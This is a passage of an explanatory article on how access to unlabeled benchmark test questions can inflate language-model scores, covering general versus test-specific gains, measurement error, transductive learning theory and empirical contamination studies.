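# How much access to unlabeled test questions inflates benchmark scores

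## What question-only exposure is and how inflation is defined

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the recipe as splitting a body of data into a training set and a test set, letting model builders do what they like with the training set, and ranking the models by their results on the test set. Each item in the test set consists of a test input, which is the question as the model receives it, and a label, which is the correct answer that the scorer compares with the model's response. A ranking loses its meaning if some of the models have learned the labels in advance, so many organisers keep the labels secret, but they often do not or cannot keep the questions secret.

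Question-only exposure means that a developer, or a training process, has had the test inputs but not the labels. The developer can still train on the inputs, which may raise the score. Measured effects range from about zero to more than 20 percentage points, depending on what the developer does with the questions.

An older name for question-only exposure is "input contamination". In *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity*, Li (2023) uses this term for cases where only the questions have entered a model's training data, and "input-and-label contamination" for cases where the answers have too, crediting the distinction to Dodge and colleagues (2021). Li considers the second generally worse, because a model can memorise question and answer as a pair, but holds that the questions alone may still give an advantage. "Contamination" usually suggests an accident, such as a web crawl that happens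 to include a benchmark, but question-only exposure also includes cases where developers use the questions on purpose.

A language model can be trained on questions without answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large number of values, step by step to improve its performance on a task. In pretraining, the long first stage, the task is usually to predict the next piece of a text, which can be any text, including a list of exam questions. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round of training on a smaller body of data chosen for a purpose. It often uses worked answers, but a developer can also fine-tune on text without them.

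The score is usually the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. A model's output is partly random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often collect several attempts per question and report pass@1, the share of attempts that are correct, averaged over all questions. A question the model solves in three of four attempts counts as 0.75 rather than 1 or 0.

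### How developers come to hold the questions

The submission server is the oldest way for entrants to get test questions without labels. Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, explains that benchmarks for language tasks commonly publish the text of the test set so that entrants can submit a file of predictions instead of their code. The organisers keep the labels and score the file. The organisers of one such benchmark, RAFT, encouraged entrants to train on the questions.

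A developer may also pay an outside group to write test questions, then receive the questions but not all of the answers, as OpenAI did with part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

The remaining route needs no agreement to share anything. Many models run only on their makers' servers, so an evaluator has to send the test questions through the company's interface (its API). The company then has the questions, at least briefly, along with its model's responses. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of abstract puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, divides its puzzles into sets to limit this exposure. According to the foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, it sends a "semi-private" set to commercial models only under agreements that the company will retain no data, and it concedes that some leakage is still possible over time. A separate private set goes to very few trusted parties.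 For ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, each of these sets holds 120 puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls only the private one "theoretically free from leakage".

Such agreements depend on the company's terms. Anthropic announced that from June 9, 2026 it would keep all prompts sent to its most capable class of models for 30 days as a safety measure. The ARC Prize Foundation then declined to run its verified tests on one of those models, Claude Fable 5, as the newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic dropped the requirement within three months, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

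Most evaluators have been less careful. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), a review of published research, found that in about 42% of the papers it covered, researchers had sent benchmark data to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a form the company could use for training, some 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in total. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company serving its own model there can collect all the test prompts that reach it, and estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Receiving prompts doesn't prove that a company trained on them, but some companies do train on prompts of this sort. Dubey notes that Google did so deliberately with its Gemma 2 models, using prompts from LMSYS,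 the group that started Chatbot Arena.

In an answers-withheld evaluation set, developers can see the questions but not the answers. In a fully hidden set, they can see neither. A semi-private set falls between the two because its status depends on whether the companies keep their promises.

### Three scores

A model's score may rise after training on the test inputs because the model got better at questions of that kind, in which case training on similar questions would have worked as well. It may also rise because the model got better at those particular questions. Dubey's experiment separates these causes by training the same starting model in three ways and scoring each version on the same test questions.

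| Score | What the model trains on beforehand | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| base | no questions of this kind | 60 |
| extra | other questions of the same kind, without labels | 64 |
| test | the test questions, without labels | 65 |

The extra questions have to match the test questions closely for this to work. Dubey draws both at random from one pool, in equal numbers, and keeps every other step of the training the same. The comparison then rests on a simple identity:

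test − base = (extra − base) + (test − extra)

The left side is the total gain, here 5 points. The first bracket is the general gain, 4 points, which the model would have got from training on any questions of the same kind. The second is the test-specific gain, 1 point, which comes from training on the test questions themselves. If a developer publishes only the scores of 60 and 65, readers can't tell how much of the gain is general and how much is test-specific.

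Dubey includes the base score as a check. If all three scores were 60, the test-specific gain would be zero, most likely because the training had done nothing. A test-specific gain of zero is therefore informative only when the general gain shows that the training had an effect. The test-specific gain can also be negative, either by chance or because the training did harm.

Outsiders cannot retrain a company's model, so they cannot produce the extra score. They can instead write or collect matched unseen questions, which are drawn in the same way as the test set but which the model has not been exposed to, and score the finished model on both sets. If the two sets are interchangeable, the expected difference is again the test-specific gain. But a new set that happens to be two points harder produces the same difference as two points of inflation.

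### Two claims a score may support

People use a benchmark score to predict how a model would do on new questions of the same kind, and to claim that it is better than a rival that had no access to the test questions. Question-only exposure affects these two uses differently.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions. The forecast is then an estimate of the model's average score over the whole pool. In the invented example, the right forecast is 64, the score of a model that trained on questions from the pool but not on those in the test. The published score of 65 is one point too high, and that error is the test-specific gain. The general gain is not an error, because the model would do better on new questions than it did before.

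Comparisons between models are more easily distorted. Suppose the exposed model scores 65 and a rival with no such training scores 62. Removing the exposed model's test-specific gain still leaves it ahead, 64 to 62. But the rival was ahead, 62 to 60, before the exposed model had this training, and the same training might have raised the rival's score to 66. The comparison can therefore be distorted by the whole gain, including the part that accurately forecasts performance on new questions.

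The ranking is correct for a reader who only wants to know which model answers more questions of this one kind, but it can mislead a reader who takes it to show which model is better at real work. Dubey gives the example of two models, A and B, of which only B has trained on the benchmark's unlabeled text. If that training improves B only on material resembling the benchmark, B's higher score is not evidence that B is better at real work. Dubey therefore thinks it is worth knowing whether a model has trained on the test text, even when the test-specific gain is zero.

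Good evidence suggests that general gains can be large enough to change how models rank. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data for each task: about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and about 600,000 mathematics examples. The lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from zero. When they instead fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, those copies outscored the untouched ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models'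 original lead.

The fine-tuning data in that study included answers, so the figures do not measure question-only exposure. They show how much training on similar questions can change a ranking even when no model has trained on the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose giving every model the same training before comparing them.

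Such gains can also be narrow. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and raised the share of it drawn from Chatbot Arena from 0% to 70%. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. This training also goes beyond question-only exposure, because it used responses as well as prompts. Still, it is close to the situation Dubey worries about with model B.

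### When adaptation is part of the system

The higher score is sometimes the correct one. Suppose a service sorts insurance claims, and every night it retrains on the unlabeled text of that day's claims before sorting them. On a benchmark, it likewise trains on the test inputs before answering them. Its customers get a system adapted to their own claims in the same way, so 65 fairly describes what they can expect and 64 is too low. The test-specific gain is not inflation here, because the system gets that gain again on every new batch.

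This defence holds only if the system adapts in use much as it did in the test. If a developer trains once on the benchmark's questions and then ships the model with its parameters fixed, customers get only the general gain. A test set may also supply 500 similar questions at once, while a user who asks one question at a time gives the system far less to adapt to. Adaptation also takes time and computing power, which the developer must be willing to provide for real customers. A comparison with other systems is fair if they also had the chance to adapt, or if it is openly presented as giving credit for adaptation.

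### How precisely a test can measure the gain

A gain of one point is small beside the chance error in most benchmark scores. If a model gets a share p of N questions right, and the questions are independent draws from the larger pool, Miller gives the standard error of the score as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The standard error is the typical distance between the observed score and the score over the whole pool. When N is large, the pool score lies within roughly two standard errors of the observed score about 95% of the time. At a score of 64%, a test of 30 questions has a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/30) = 0.088, or 8.8 points, so the 95% range is about ±17 points. With 500 questions, the size of the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.1 points and the range is about ±4 points.

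Even this is too optimistic for the small test. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations and found that with 100 questions the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at extreme scores, giving a standard error of zero to a model that gets all 30 questions right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

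Related questions also add to the error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each problem template. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10.

Repeated attempts at each question reduce the standard error, but only up to a limit. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and unlimited attempts would reduce it by two thirds. On 30 questions, that would still leave a standard error of about five points. The remaining error comes from the choice of questions, and only adding more questions reduces it.

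Measuring the test-specific gain is easier than these figures suggest, because the extra and test versions of the model answer the same questions, so random variation in question difficulty largely cancels. Suppose that on 500 questions the test version gets 15 right that the extra version got wrong, and gets 10 wrong that the extra version got right. The net gain is 5 questions, or one point. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 3 points. Using the question-by-question differences, as Miller advises, reduces it to 1 point. The gain is still no larger than its standard error, and it would take about 2,000 questions with the same pattern of changes for the gain to be twice its standard error. An outsider who compares scores on a test set with scores on matched unseen questions cannot pair the answers, so the standard error stays at 3 points. To deal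 with sampling error, Dubey drew new sets of questions between 20 and 100 times for each of 25 tasks.

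## What theory says inputs without answers can reveal

Learning theorists studied question-only exposure long before language models existed. They call it transductive learning, in which the learner receives the test inputs in advance, without their labels, and may use them in training. Their work explains how unlabeled questions can raise a score and sets limits on the gain. Most of it deals with the simplest case, in which every input has one of two labels.

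### Vapnik's case for transduction

In the 1970s, Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, introduced the idea of predicting labels for specific inputs without first learning a general rule. In ordinary learning, which he calls inductive, the learner uses labeled examples to estimate a rule for every possible input and then applies it to the test inputs. In his chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006), Vapnik argues that a learner who only needs labels for certain inputs should predict those labels directly. Finding a general rule is harder than the task requires, because the rule also has to be right about inputs that will never come up.

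Counting shows what the learner saves. Infinitely many straight lines cross a sheet of paper with 20 dots on it, but they divide the dots in only a limited number of ways. A learner who knows the dots can treat all lines that divide them alike as one choice. It can also rank the possible labelings by plausibility before it sees any label. Suppose that chance splits 2ℓ inputs into ℓ labeled examples and ℓ test inputs, and that the learner picks from a group of N labelings which it fixed beforehand. Vapnik shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, every labeling in the group satisfies

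test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/η))/ℓ)

With ℓ = 1,000 and η = 0.05, the square root is larger than 1 if the group contains all 2^2,000 labelings, so the guarantee places no limit on the test error. If the ranking has cut the group to a million labelings, the square root is 0.13, so the test error is at most 13 points above the training error. The inputs help only if this smaller group contains a nearly correct labeling. That depends on an assumption about how inputs relate to labels, which unlabeled inputs can't confirm.

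### The transductive support vector machine

A support vector machine sorts inputs into two classes. It treats each input as a point in a space of many dimensions. For a document, each dimension can record how often a particular word occurs. The machine finds the flat boundary that separates the two classes of labeled points with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. An ordinary support vector machine measures the margin using only the labeled points. Vapnik proposed a transductive version that also includes the unlabeled test points, and Thorsten Joachims made it practical for large text collections in 1999.

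Write the boundary as w·x + b = 0 and the labels y as +1 or −1. As Joachims sets it out in his chapter of Chapelle and colleagues' book, the transductive machine minimises

½ w·w + C Σ ξᵢ + C* Σ ξⱼ*

where every labeled point must satisfy yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and every test point must satisfy the same condition with a guessed label yⱼ*. A small w means a wide margin. Each ξ (at least zero) measures how far a point falls short of the margin, and C and C* set the price of a shortfall for labeled and test points. The difficulty is that the guessed labels are themselves unknowns. Exact methods could handle fewer than 100 test examples in reasonable time, so Joachims' program searches for a good solution instead:

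1. Train an ordinary support vector machine on the labeled points and use it to guess a label for each test point. Shift the boundary until the share of positive guesses matches the share in the training set.
2. Fit a new boundary to all the points, with C* set low so that the guesses count for little.
3. Find one positive and one negative test point whose labels, if swapped, would reduce the total cost. Swap them and fit the boundary again.
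4. Keep swapping while raising C* in stages to its final value.

Fixing the share of positives is essential for text. Joachims notes that the widest margin usually comes from putting every test document in the same class, which he considers a sign of a problem with the method. The guesses in step 1 are an early form of pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used in training as if they were correct.

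The method assumes that the boundary between classes runs through regions with few points. Joachims illustrates this with six short documents whose words fall into two groups, one about nuclear physics and one about cooking. Only the first and last documents have labels. A flat boundary can produce any of the 16 possible labelings of the other four, but the one with the widest margin separates all six by topic, with three on each side. The third document is grouped with the first, even though they share no informative word, because the pattern of words across the unlabeled documents connects them.

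Joachims found a similar result with real news stories from the Reuters-21578 collection, using 9,603 training documents and 3,299 test documents. For each of the ten most frequent topics, he had each method pick as many test documents as truly belonged to the topic, measured the share of picks that were correct, and averaged the results across topics. The transductive machine's advantage was largest with very few labeled documents, and the ordinary machine caught up as the number of labels grew. With 17 labeled documents, the advantage increased as the test set grew from 206 to 3,299 documents, though the gains were levelling off by then.

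Other applications had mixed results, according to the same chapter. In one study of net news articles, the transductive machine almost halved the error with 16 labeled examples. It made little difference on standard small benchmarks, and it did significantly worse than the ordinary machine in predicting protein functions. Joachims suggests that such failures may occur because a wide margin is the wrong thing to look for in some problems, or because the search stops at a poor solution.

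The Reuters experiment compares a learner that has the test inputs with one that has no unlabeled documents. In Dubey's terms, it measures test − base and has no extra version. The same groups of words presumably appear in other Reuters stories, so an unknown part of the gain didn't depend on having the test inputs themselves.

### The threshold example

A different branch of the theory counts errors in a game called online learning. In each round, a learner sees an input and predicts its label, and then an adversary announces the correct label. The adversary may choose the label after hearing the prediction, but a single rule from an agreed class must fit all its labels so far. In the transductive version, the adversary must reveal all the inputs before the first round. In a talk on *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Shafer (2025) compares this to predicting football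 results after the season's fixture list is published.

Suppose the inputs are points on the real line, and each point has label 1 if it is at or above an unknown threshold and label 0 if it is below. If the adversary reveals the points one at a time, it can force an error in every round. It first presents 0.5. If the learner predicts 0, the adversary announces 1, so the threshold is at or below 0.5, and presents 0.25 next. If the learner predicts 1, the adversary announces 0, so the threshold is above 0.5, and presents 0.75 next. Each round leaves an interval of possible thresholds, and the next point splits that interval, so the adversary can force errors indefinitely.

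Now suppose the learner knows all n points in advance. The threshold can fall in n + 1 positions among them, so only n + 1 labelings are possible. In each round, the learner predicts the label that most of the remaining labelings give to the point, then discards the labelings that were wrong. Each error therefore eliminates at least half of the remaining labelings. Since the correct labeling always remains, the learner can make at most log₂(n + 1) errors. For 1,023 points, that is 10 errors, compared with as many as 1,023 when the learner doesn't know the points in advance.

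No learner can guarantee fewer than 10 errors. The adversary can list the middle point first, then the two quarter points, then the four midpoints of the remaining gaps, and so on through ten levels, forcing one error at each level. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Shafer, 2023) uses this ordering to prove a general lower bound. The task is much easier if the points are listed from left to right, because the learner can predict 0 until it is wrong and 1 from then on, making at most one error.

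The halving argument works for any finite set of N labelings and gives at most log₂ N errors. But it ignores the computation needed to compare how many surviving labelings favour each label. Wu (2026), in *The Complexity of Oracle-Efficient Realizable Transductive Learning*, studied learners that can access the class of rules only through a limited number of queries, each returning the rule that best fits some weighted data. This is closer to how people train models in practice. For some classes, such learners must make on the order of √(n log₂ N) errors on n points. With 10,000 points and log₂ N = 100, that is about 1,000 errors, ignoring constant factors, while halving would make at most 100.

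### How much advance knowledge can save

Two numbers describe how rich a class of rules is. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every combination of labels. For thresholds it is 1, because with two points, no threshold can label the left one 1 and the right one 0. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors an adversary can force by revealing inputs one at a time, however well the learner plays. One can picture it as a tree of inputs in which each input's label determines the next input. If every path through the tree contains d inputs and has a rule in the class that fits it, the Littlestone dimension is at least d. For thresholds such trees can be arbitrarily deep, so the dimension is infinite.

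Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour introduced the game with a published list in the 1990s. Hanneke and colleagues later proved that as the list grows, the number of errors can follow only three patterns, and that the two dimensions determine which one applies.

| Class of rules | Example | Worst-case errors, inputs one at a time | Worst-case errors, all n inputs known |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite VC dimension | every labeling is possible | n | n |
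| finite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone dimension | thresholds | n | grows like log n |
| finite Littlestone dimension d | exactly one input has label 1 | at most d | at most d |

The saving is largest in the middle row. A class with VC dimension v can label n points in at most (en/v)^v ways, where e ≈ 2.718, so halving makes at most v log₂(en/v) errors. Flat boundaries in nine dimensions have VC dimension 10. With 1,000 points known in advance, the learner makes at most 80 errors. If the learner didn't know the points in advance, an adversary could force 1,000. Knowing the inputs doesn't help in the top row, because the labels of some inputs give no information about the labels of the others.

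For classes in the bottom row, how much knowing the inputs could help remained an open question for 30 years. In 1997 Ben-David, Kushilevitz and Mansour described classes where it cut the errors from d to two thirds of d, and proved that the errors could never fall below the order of √(log d). The paper behind Shafer's talk, by Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), closed the gap. It proved that for every class the learner must expect at least on the order of √d errors in the worst case, and that for every d there is a class where that many suffice. If d is 10,000, knowing the inputs in advance saves nothing for some classes and at best reduces the errors to around 100, up to a constant factor that nobody has yet determined.

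Chase and colleagues explain their best case with a guessing game. A player guesses the code for a number between 0 and 63, one digit at a time, and hears the right digit after each guess. If the code is the number in six-digit binary, such as 110101 for 53, an adversary can force an error on every digit. If the code is instead a row of 64 digits with a single 1 marking the number's position, a player who always guesses 0 makes at most one error and still learns the number by the end. The class that Chase and colleagues construct similarly spreads information about the correct rule over a great many labels that are easy to predict. The learner collects this information from its correct predictions, which works only because the adversary confirms each one.

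All these bounds cover the worst list an adversary could write. In *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, Hanneke and Wang (2026) instead fixed a list and studied how errors accumulate along it. They found the same three patterns, but under different conditions on the class.

### Randomly drawn inputs

Benchmark questions are closer to a random draw from a pool than to an adversary's list, and for random draws the worst-case theory is much less favourable to unlabeled data. In the standard model, known as PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), the learner receives labeled examples at random and must do well on new inputs from the same source. Up to a constant factor, the number of labeled examples it needs is

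(v + ln(1/δ))/ε

where v is the VC dimension, ε the error rate it may have, and δ the probability that it fails to reach that rate. Shafer points out that this number is the same whether or not the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. A learner who knows the distribution can generate as many unlabeled inputs as it wants, so in the worst case no supply of them reduces the need for labels by more than a constant factor.

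A small example shows why. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 equally likely yes-or-no questions, and every combination of answers is equally likely. The learner has read all the questions. After 1,000 random draws with answers, it still won't have seen the answers to about 37% of the pool. It can only guess at those, so its error rate is about 18%. A learner who had not read the questions beforehand would do equally well. Chase and colleagues note that the hard cases behind the formula have this structure, with known inputs and labels that are unrelated to one another.

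On random data, transductive learning is never harder than ordinary learning, because a learner with a good general rule can apply it to the test inputs. Vapnik's proof helps explain why it is not much easier either. To bound a general rule's error on unseen inputs, he first bounds how far its error can differ between two random samples, which is a transductive problem, and then extends the result to the whole population. Chase and colleagues accordingly describe the two settings as needing similar numbers of labeled examples.

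Vapnik nevertheless holds that transduction has an advantage, because the extension to the population relies on rough estimates and only a transductive learner can rank labelings after looking at the inputs. The two positions are compatible because the PAC formula describes the least helpful distribution, while the advantage Vapnik describes depends on inputs whose arrangement gives information about their labels, as with the news stories. If the inputs form two well-separated clusters and each has a single label, one labeled example from each is enough to label everything.

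### Without feedback

The large reduction in errors in the online game doesn't extend to a test set whose answers are withheld. An online learner is told the correct label after every prediction and uses it to rule out labelings. A developer who has only the questions gets no such feedback and can't narrow the list of possible labelings. In the threshold example with 1,023 known points, the best option without feedback is to place the threshold in the middle. This produces 256 errors on average if all 1,024 positions are equally likely, and 512 in the worst case, compared with a worst case of 10 with feedback.

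*Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (Hanneke, Raman and colleagues, 2024) extends the three patterns to problems with an unlimited set of labels, which would include questions with free-form answers, so the number of possible answers is not the obstacle. Here too, the learner is told the correct label after each round.

The argument behind the transductive support vector machine carries over better, because that method never sees a test label. It still needs some label information from elsewhere, since the inputs alone can show that there are two clusters but not which label belongs to which. Joachims' machine had as few as 17 labeled documents. A language model can draw on its earlier training and use its own answers to the test questions as pseudo-labels. Whether that improves the score depends on two conditions that can't be verified by theory alone. Related questions must tend to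 have related answers or call for related methods, and the model's first guesses must be right often enough. If most of the guesses in a cluster are wrong, a method that favours consistent labels within clusters will tend to make the rest wrong too.

Clusters of this sort are a property of the source of the questions, so enough matched unseen questions would reveal them too. This suggests that much of any such gain should be general rather than specific to the test.

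## Training on the text of the test questions

The simplest way to use unlabeled test questions is to train a model to predict their text. As in pretraining, each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the piece of text that actually comes next. For a question x and its answer y, the probability of the whole text splits into two terms:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures how well the model predicts the question, and the second measures how well it predicts the answer given the question. A benchmark score depends on the second term, but training on questions alone directly improves only the first. The model learns which topics, words and phrasings are common on the test, but it can't memorise which answer goes with which question because this training never pairs them.

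Such training can still change the second term, because both terms depend on the same parameters. If a test consists of hospital notes and the model was trained on few of them, learning to predict such notes teaches it which abbreviations and words occur together. It may then need fewer labeled examples to sort the notes into categories. As in the theory of transduction, this works only if related inputs tend to have related labels. A model already trained on enough text of this kind gains little from the extra training, which may disturb its existing abilities.

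Jin and colleagues (2021), whom Dubey cites, argue that the benefit also depends on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label. A film critic forms an opinion and then writes the review, so reviews fall into groups by opinion, and a model can learn those groups from the reviews alone. A translator starts with a sentence and then translates it. On this reasoning, knowing which sentences are common should reveal little about how to translate them.

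Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, class training on test inputs as transductive learning rather than contamination, though they expect it to raise scores by adapting the model to the kind of text in the test. They do count it as contamination when the test scores how well a model predicts a text, because the text is then the answer.

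### Dubey's experiment

RAFT, the benchmark whose organisers encouraged entrants to train on its questions, supplies 50 labeled examples and a larger unlabeled test set for each task. Dubey recreated this situation with 25 other English text classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or detecting spam emails. For each task, Dubey drew n test texts, n other unlabeled texts from the same source, and either 50 or 100 labeled examples.

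The main experiment used BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next piece of text. Both are small, older models. The base, extra and test versions of each model trained on the labeled examples before classifying the test texts. With repeated draws, this came to 81,000 trained models. The table gives the average general and test-specific gains in percentage points.

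| Labeled examples | Unlabeled texts (n) | BERT, general | BERT, test-specific | GPT-2, general | GPT-2, test-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | −0.39 | 4.4 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 500 | 3.5 | 0.48 | 4.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.2 | −0.08 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | −0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 6.3 | −0.01 |
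| 100 | 500 | 6.1 | −0.16 | 3.9 | −0.21 |

Averaged over all 16 combinations, training on other unlabeled texts raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Using the test texts instead added another 0.01 points.

Gains on some tasks and losses on others could average out to near zero, so Dubey also examined each task separately. With all settings combined, 12 tasks had a positive test-specific gain and 13 a negative one, and none exceeded one point in either direction. BERT gained 3 points or more on a few tasks in particular settings, but these gains followed no consistent pattern. None of the task-level tests was statistically significant.

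To check whether the models had trained too little to memorise the test texts, Dubey had GPT-2 go through the unlabeled texts twice instead of once. The training loss, which measures errors in predicting the texts, fell by 20% on average, but classification accuracy dropped below that of the base version. This is a sign of overfitting, in which a model fits its training texts so closely that it gets worse at other things. Accuracy dropped about equally whether the model had overfitted to the test texts or to the others, so memorising the test questions gave it no advantage on them.

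In a further experiment, closer to current practice, Dubey trained Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on complete prompts. Each prompt contained an instruction, the list of possible categories and a text, but no answer. The model then classified 100 test texts per task without having trained on any labeled examples. Training on prompts again raised accuracy, and prompts from the test set again helped no more than other prompts. The result was the same when Dubey joined eight texts into one long training sequence, as developers often do in pretraining.

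Dubey also ran a contamination detector by Oren and colleagues on the models trained with joined texts. The detector tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their original order than in shuffled orders. On a news-topic task with 500 test texts, it returned a p-value of 0.015 for the model trained on the test texts and 0.33 for the model trained on other texts. At the conventional threshold of 0.05, it correctly flagged only the first model. But that model's test-specific gain was indistinguishable from zero, so a positive result from such a detector doesn't prove that a score is inflated.

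The repeated draws were essential because even an average over 25 tasks can't settle whether a one-point gain is real if each task has only one draw. Most benchmarks have only one set of labeled examples and one test set per task. Dubey simulated this 500 times by keeping one randomly chosen draw for each of the 25 tasks, with 100 labeled examples and 500 test texts, and rerunning the analysis. In 47% of these reruns, there was a significant test-specific gain or loss, although the full data show neither. The smallest effect that counted as significant was about one percentage point at 50% accuracy, slightly more than the average gap between neighbouring entries on RAFT's leaderboard.

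Dubey acknowledges that other tasks may behave differently from these 25, none of which requires long reasoning, and that Mistral 7B may have seen some of the datasets in its original training, which could shrink both gains. Dubey also notes that the experiment doesn't cover training on a model's own guesses at the labels, developers adapting their methods after reading the test texts, or test texts entering a model's initial pretraining.

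### Exposure during pretraining

Test questions that enter pretraining by accident make up a tiny share of the training text. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, recreated this situation for translation, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained on 325 billion tokens (pieces of words). They first removed test items that already occurred in the training data, then resumed training from intermediate versions of the models with test material mixed in. Some versions received only the source sentences (the test inputs), some only the reference translations, and some both.

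The scores are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. Training on sentences paired with their translations raised the larger model's score by up to 30 points and the smaller one's by about 9. Training on the source sentences alone helped in only some languages, and repeating them up to 100 times made little difference.

To find out how much of any improvement was specific to the test, Kocyigit and colleagues also scored the models on the following year's test, which none of the models had been trained on. With source-only exposure, the models improved by about the same amount on both tests. Because the researchers compared improvements rather than raw scores, a harder new test wouldn't automatically look like inflation on the old one. The evidence is still limited because they had the resources for only one training run per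 condition, the two tests share only five language pairs, and a one-point change in BLEU doesn't mean the same thing at every score level.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, found much the same for code. They tested two large models with public pretraining data, LLaMA and StarCoder, on translating programs between languages and describing them in English. For each task, they took 100 functions from the pretraining data and wrote the correct answers by hand, so that the models could have seen only the questions. They then renamed variables and functions to produce versions the models had not seen.

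Scores on the exposed items were between 3.95% lower and 3.41% higher than scores on the renamed ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. These percentages are relative changes in measures of similarity to a reference answer, so the 3.95% drop was from 54.17 to 52.03. In separate tests where the models had seen questions and answers together, scores were 5.6% to 21.8% higher, and all of the differences were significant.

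The significance tests are weaker than they look because each compares five repeated runs on the same 100 functions. They account for randomness in the models' outputs but not for how the results might vary with a different set of functions.

Yang and colleagues also trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, from scratch with test questions mixed into the training data, and again found no significant effect. This adds little evidence, because even questions paired with their answers had no significant effect on these models, probably because the researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 100,000 examples for 50 passes. When they skipped fine-tuning, training on the pairs raised GPT-2's score for translating Java into C# from 21.0 to 34.8. They didn't run this check for questions alone, which might also have an effect that fine-tuning hides.

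Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, appear to contradict these findings. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch, three times per condition, and got higher average scores when the training data included the text of the test items.

| Test | Score | No exposure | Text only | Text with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, opinions in film reviews | accuracy | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
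| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | accuracy | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | word overlap (F1) | 9.1 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, news summaries | word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 24.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |

Even after the 6.6-point rise on SST-2, all three versions scored below the 55.8% that always answering "positive" would get on this set. All the MMLU scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The gains on the other two tests are more plausible, although the summaries scored slightly lower for coherence after text-only exposure. As more copies were added, performance on the first three tests rose at first, began to fall at around ten copies, and at 20 copies was sometimes below that of the unexposed model.

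Jiang and colleagues did not train a version on other passages or articles of the same kind, so their figures show the total gain from the added text, not how much of it came from using the test's own text. Their small models were trained on only 3.3 billion tokens, so any additional news text might have improved their scores.

Palavalli and colleagues did make this comparison, with a larger version of GPT-2. Before fine-tuning, they trained it either on test items or on an equal number of other items from the same datasets. In most comparisons, the two versions scored about equally. The test items included answers, so the result does not measure the effect of seeing questions alone. But it suggests that the gains Jiang and colleagues found may also have come largely from training on that kind of text, rather than on the test questions themselves.

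### Comparing exposed and unexposed questions

Outsiders who cannot retrain a model can still search the web for test questions and compare the model's scores on the questions they find with its scores on the rest. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, did this for six multiple-choice benchmarks. They searched for each question together with its correct answer and checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers train on. They separated pages that had only the question from pages that also had the answer.

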